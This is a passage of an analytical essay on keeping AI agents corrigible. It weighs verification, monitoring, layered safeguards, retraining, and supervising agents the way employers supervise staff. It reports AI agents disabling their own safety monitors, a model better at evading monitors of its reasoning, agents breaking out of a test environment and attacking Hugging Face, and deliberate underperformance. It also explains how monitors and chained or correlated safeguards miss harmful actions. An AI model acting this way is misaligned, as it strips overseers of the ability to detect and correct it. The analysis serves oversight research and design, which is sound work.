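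Nayebi also gives an exception for a finite horizon. If a verifier only has to determine whether an agent could violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, a randomised check is supposed to give an answer in a reasonable time, without revealing private data or anything else beyond whether the agent is safe. The time needed grows only polynomially, which roughly means that it doesn't increase exponentially with a longer horizon or a larger agent.

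This result seems too strong as stated. Its definition of a safe agent requires the chance of a violation within the horizon to be exactly zero. Consider an agent that guesses the solution to a difficult puzzle at random and disables its switch only if the guess is right. It is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For many kinds of puzzle, computer scientists believe that no fast method, even a randomized one, can always decide whether a solution exists. If only one of $2^{100}$ possible guesses is right, sampled runs would practically never reveal the danger.

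The exception would be more plausible if we also assumed that unsafe agents violate corrigibility with at least some noticeable probability. A verifier could then run the agent many times and look for violations. But this is sampling, so ruling out a violation rate above one in a million would again take about three million runs without a violation.

The horizon may also be much shorter than the task. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, as in current adversarial tests. If the invoice agent used 500 tokens per step, a horizon of 5,000 tokens would cover ten steps, or two of the week's 200 invoices. The verifier could repeat the check from the agent's new state after every two invoices, but the agent would have to wait for each result, and the process would begin to resemble monitoring.

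### When oversight needs the agent's cooperation

Monitoring may depend on the cooperation of the agent being monitored. The invoice agent helps its overseers by recording its real reasons, reporting what its sub-agents did and leaving the alerts switched on. An agent that resists correction may do none of this. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal monitoring while doing assigned work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

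OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company was developing evaluations to look for such a tendency, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that it had revised a review check for its coding agents. Infobae reports that OpenAI returned to one of the cases in December and attributed the agent's behaviour to an overly broad reading of an instruction. That explanation covers only one case, so it doesn't settle whether the models have a wider tendency to evade monitoring. The distinction matters for retraining but much less for monitoring, because an agent that switches off an alert by mistake leaves the same gap as one that does it on purpose.

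If an agent can silence its monitor, a quiet week is worthless as evidence. Suppose the invoice firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would work against the monitor, and a cooperative agent gets through a week without an alarm 90% of the time because false alarms are rare. If an uncooperative agent can always silence the monitor, then after a quiet week the firm should put the chance that its agent is uncooperative at

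$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 11\%,$$

slightly higher than before. Now suppose the agent can't reach the monitor, and an uncooperative agent would get through the week without an alarm only 20% of the time. The same quiet week then lowers the chance to about 2.4%.

The obvious reply is to put the monitor out of the agent's reach. Schneider already requires this, because a program that can change its monitor's rules or memory can defeat it. The monitor must also receive a correct and complete account of what the program does. The invoice firm can meet both requirements fairly easily. The harness can run on a separate account, the bank can send its own record of transfers, and the agent doesn't need to edit the monitoring software to pay an invoice. The firm can also have the bank refuse transfers whenever the monitor stops reporting.

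Isolating the monitor is much harder for an AI company whose agents write and repair its software, since some of that software may belong to the monitoring system. Keeping agents away from all of it takes human labour, so it costs more the more of its engineering a company automates. Isolation also protects only the monitor's software. If the monitor judges an agent by its written reasoning, the agent still supplies the evidence. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The bank's records of an agent's actions are harder for the agent to influence, but they don't establish its motives.

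Outside assessors can examine the monitor without relying on the company's account of it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to have six people work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A clean monitoring record mainly supports the claim about internal use, and it is weak evidence even for that unless subversion would have been detectable.

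### Layers that fail independently

A monitor does not have to catch everything if other safeguards catch what it misses. OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, with alignment training, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, and any one of them can block an action. If they fail independently, only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of harmful actions get past all three.

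Shared weaknesses can undo most of this benefit. Suppose that all three safeguards miss the same 5% of harmful actions, and that their other misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, but together they now miss just over 5%, about fifty times as much as if all their misses were independent. Adding ten more safeguards that also miss those actions would not bring this below 5%. A firm that has three copies of one model review each payment should therefore expect much less than three times the protection of one copy. A spending limit, a bank record and a phone call to the supplier are likely to fail for different reasons.

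How the layers are connected also matters. OpenAI's internal monitoring works partly as a chain, from activation probes up to people. To the extent that a later stage examines only what an earlier one has passed on, it cannot catch what the earlier one missed, so misses add up. Three stages that each recognise 90% of the harmful actions that reach them would together confirm only $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Such a chain reduces false alarms, saves computing power and helps decide what people should look at. To reduce misses, a firm needs safeguards that examine the action separately and can each stop it.

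Layers also have to act before the harm is done, but MI9 blocked far fewer violations than it detected in its own test. Anthropic's study of testers suggests that people are a weak last layer when there are many alerts. Independent layers can still protect a firm well against actions it can recognise and hold. They reduce the harm an incorrigible agent does but do not make the agent corrigible.

### Monitoring as evidence for retraining

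Monitoring can, however, help make the next version of an agent more corrigible. If the invoice agent ignores a stop order, the firm can block its payments and the vendor can turn the case into a test for the next model. OpenAI turned real incidents into tests for its long-running model, and reports that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in use. It recommends that tests resemble real deployments in the mix of situations and the length of runs. It also concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so monitoring has to supply new cases.

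This reply answers much of the objection that monitors detect only behaviour, because training can change the disposition behind the behaviour. But the developer learns only from failures that someone noticed. Suppose an agent has 50 failures a month and the monitor catches 40. Retraining removes 90% of the failures the monitor would catch and none of the others, leaving 14 a month, of which the monitor catches four. The agent has improved, since failures have dropped by 72%. But alarms have dropped by 90%, so anyone who looked only at the alarms would overestimate the improvement, and the monitor now catches only 29% of failures, down from 80%.

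Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, cites Astra's underperformance as an example of how misalignment may become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. The problem would be worse if training taught the model to evade the monitor as well as avoid the behaviour. A developer can guard against this by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only to check the results. If alarms from the training monitor drop sharply but alarms from the other don't, the model has probably learned to satisfy the training monitor.

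Retraining also works slowly. It can help when failures are frequent enough to notice and small enough to survive, such as duplicate payments that suppliers return. It cannot prevent an irreversible first failure, and the record of good behaviour starts again with each new model.

### Supervising agents like employees

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, by the journalist Timothy Lee, challenges the premise that a firm needs a corrigible agent. Employers have never been able to prove that their staff have good intentions. They limit access, review important work and keep the power to reverse decisions, and most people are comfortable hiring others on those terms. Lee argues that many of these methods will also work with AI agents, some of them better than they do with people.

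Lee's best example is limiting access. An employee does many jobs, so an employer who restricts her too tightly gets in her way. With an agent, a firm can create a fresh copy for each task, put it in a sandbox with only the files it needs, and delete the copy if the result is bad. Software companies already run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review the code, release it to perhaps 1% of users first, and track every change so that they can reverse it. Lee found that approving Claude Code's individual steps was annoying and not very effective, so his argument doesn't depend on constant approval. He wants people to make the higher-level decisions and agents to do routine work within them.

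The case is strong where work is easy to isolate and reverse and there is time to review it. Draft code meets these conditions better than a bank transfer. Gradual release also reveals more when the agent takes many actions. If the invoice firm gave a new agent 1% of its 200 weekly payments, it would need almost three years to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one payment in a hundred. A company that sends 10,000 actions a week through its trial would see the same fault about 100 times in the first week. Neither trial would reveal an agent that behaves well only while its share of the work is small, which is the King Lear problem again.

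The usual objection to human review is that it takes too long. Lee quotes a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who warned that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on expensive human checks. He thinks organisations can avoid this choice by reviewing plans and finished work instead of every step. One reader replied that a factory investment is a convenient example because a few weeks' delay hardly matters, whereas a bodyguard can't wait for approval. In the discussion on Understanding AI, Lee accepts that combat is one of the harder cases and expects militaries to hand over some decisions to AI, with bad results. He still expects people to decide where to send drones and what kinds of targets to attack. This division works if those higher-level decisions remain slow, but if an opponent's systems force them to speed up too, people won't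 have time to review them either.

Another reader pointed out that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. This objection became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Firms can no longer assume that current models are unable to break out, though one escape doesn't show that every sandbox will fail. The comparison with employees is also weaker when many agents share one model, because ten copies of an agent may all make the same mistake or respond to the same malicious message, whereas ten clerks probably have different weaknesses and loyalties.

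An agent may not have to persuade anyone if people defer to it as an expert. Lee answers that institutions learn from the mistake of deferring too readily. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and he thinks the profession learned to check. To learn this way, people have to notice the error, trace it to the agent and survive the loss. A court can reject a brief with invented cases, but a well-argued plan with a hidden flaw may pass review many times before anyone has a reason to question it.

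Lee attributes much of the remaining disagreement to different intuitions about how much intelligence can achieve compared with knowledge, relationships and physical resources. Another reply in the discussion is that people will often know things the agent doesn't. The finance director may know from a phone call that a supplier's deliveries are in dispute, and a more intelligent agent without that fact would still be wrong to pay. Her advantage lasts only while the agent lacks access to such facts, and firms have a strong incentive to provide that access because it improves the agent's work.
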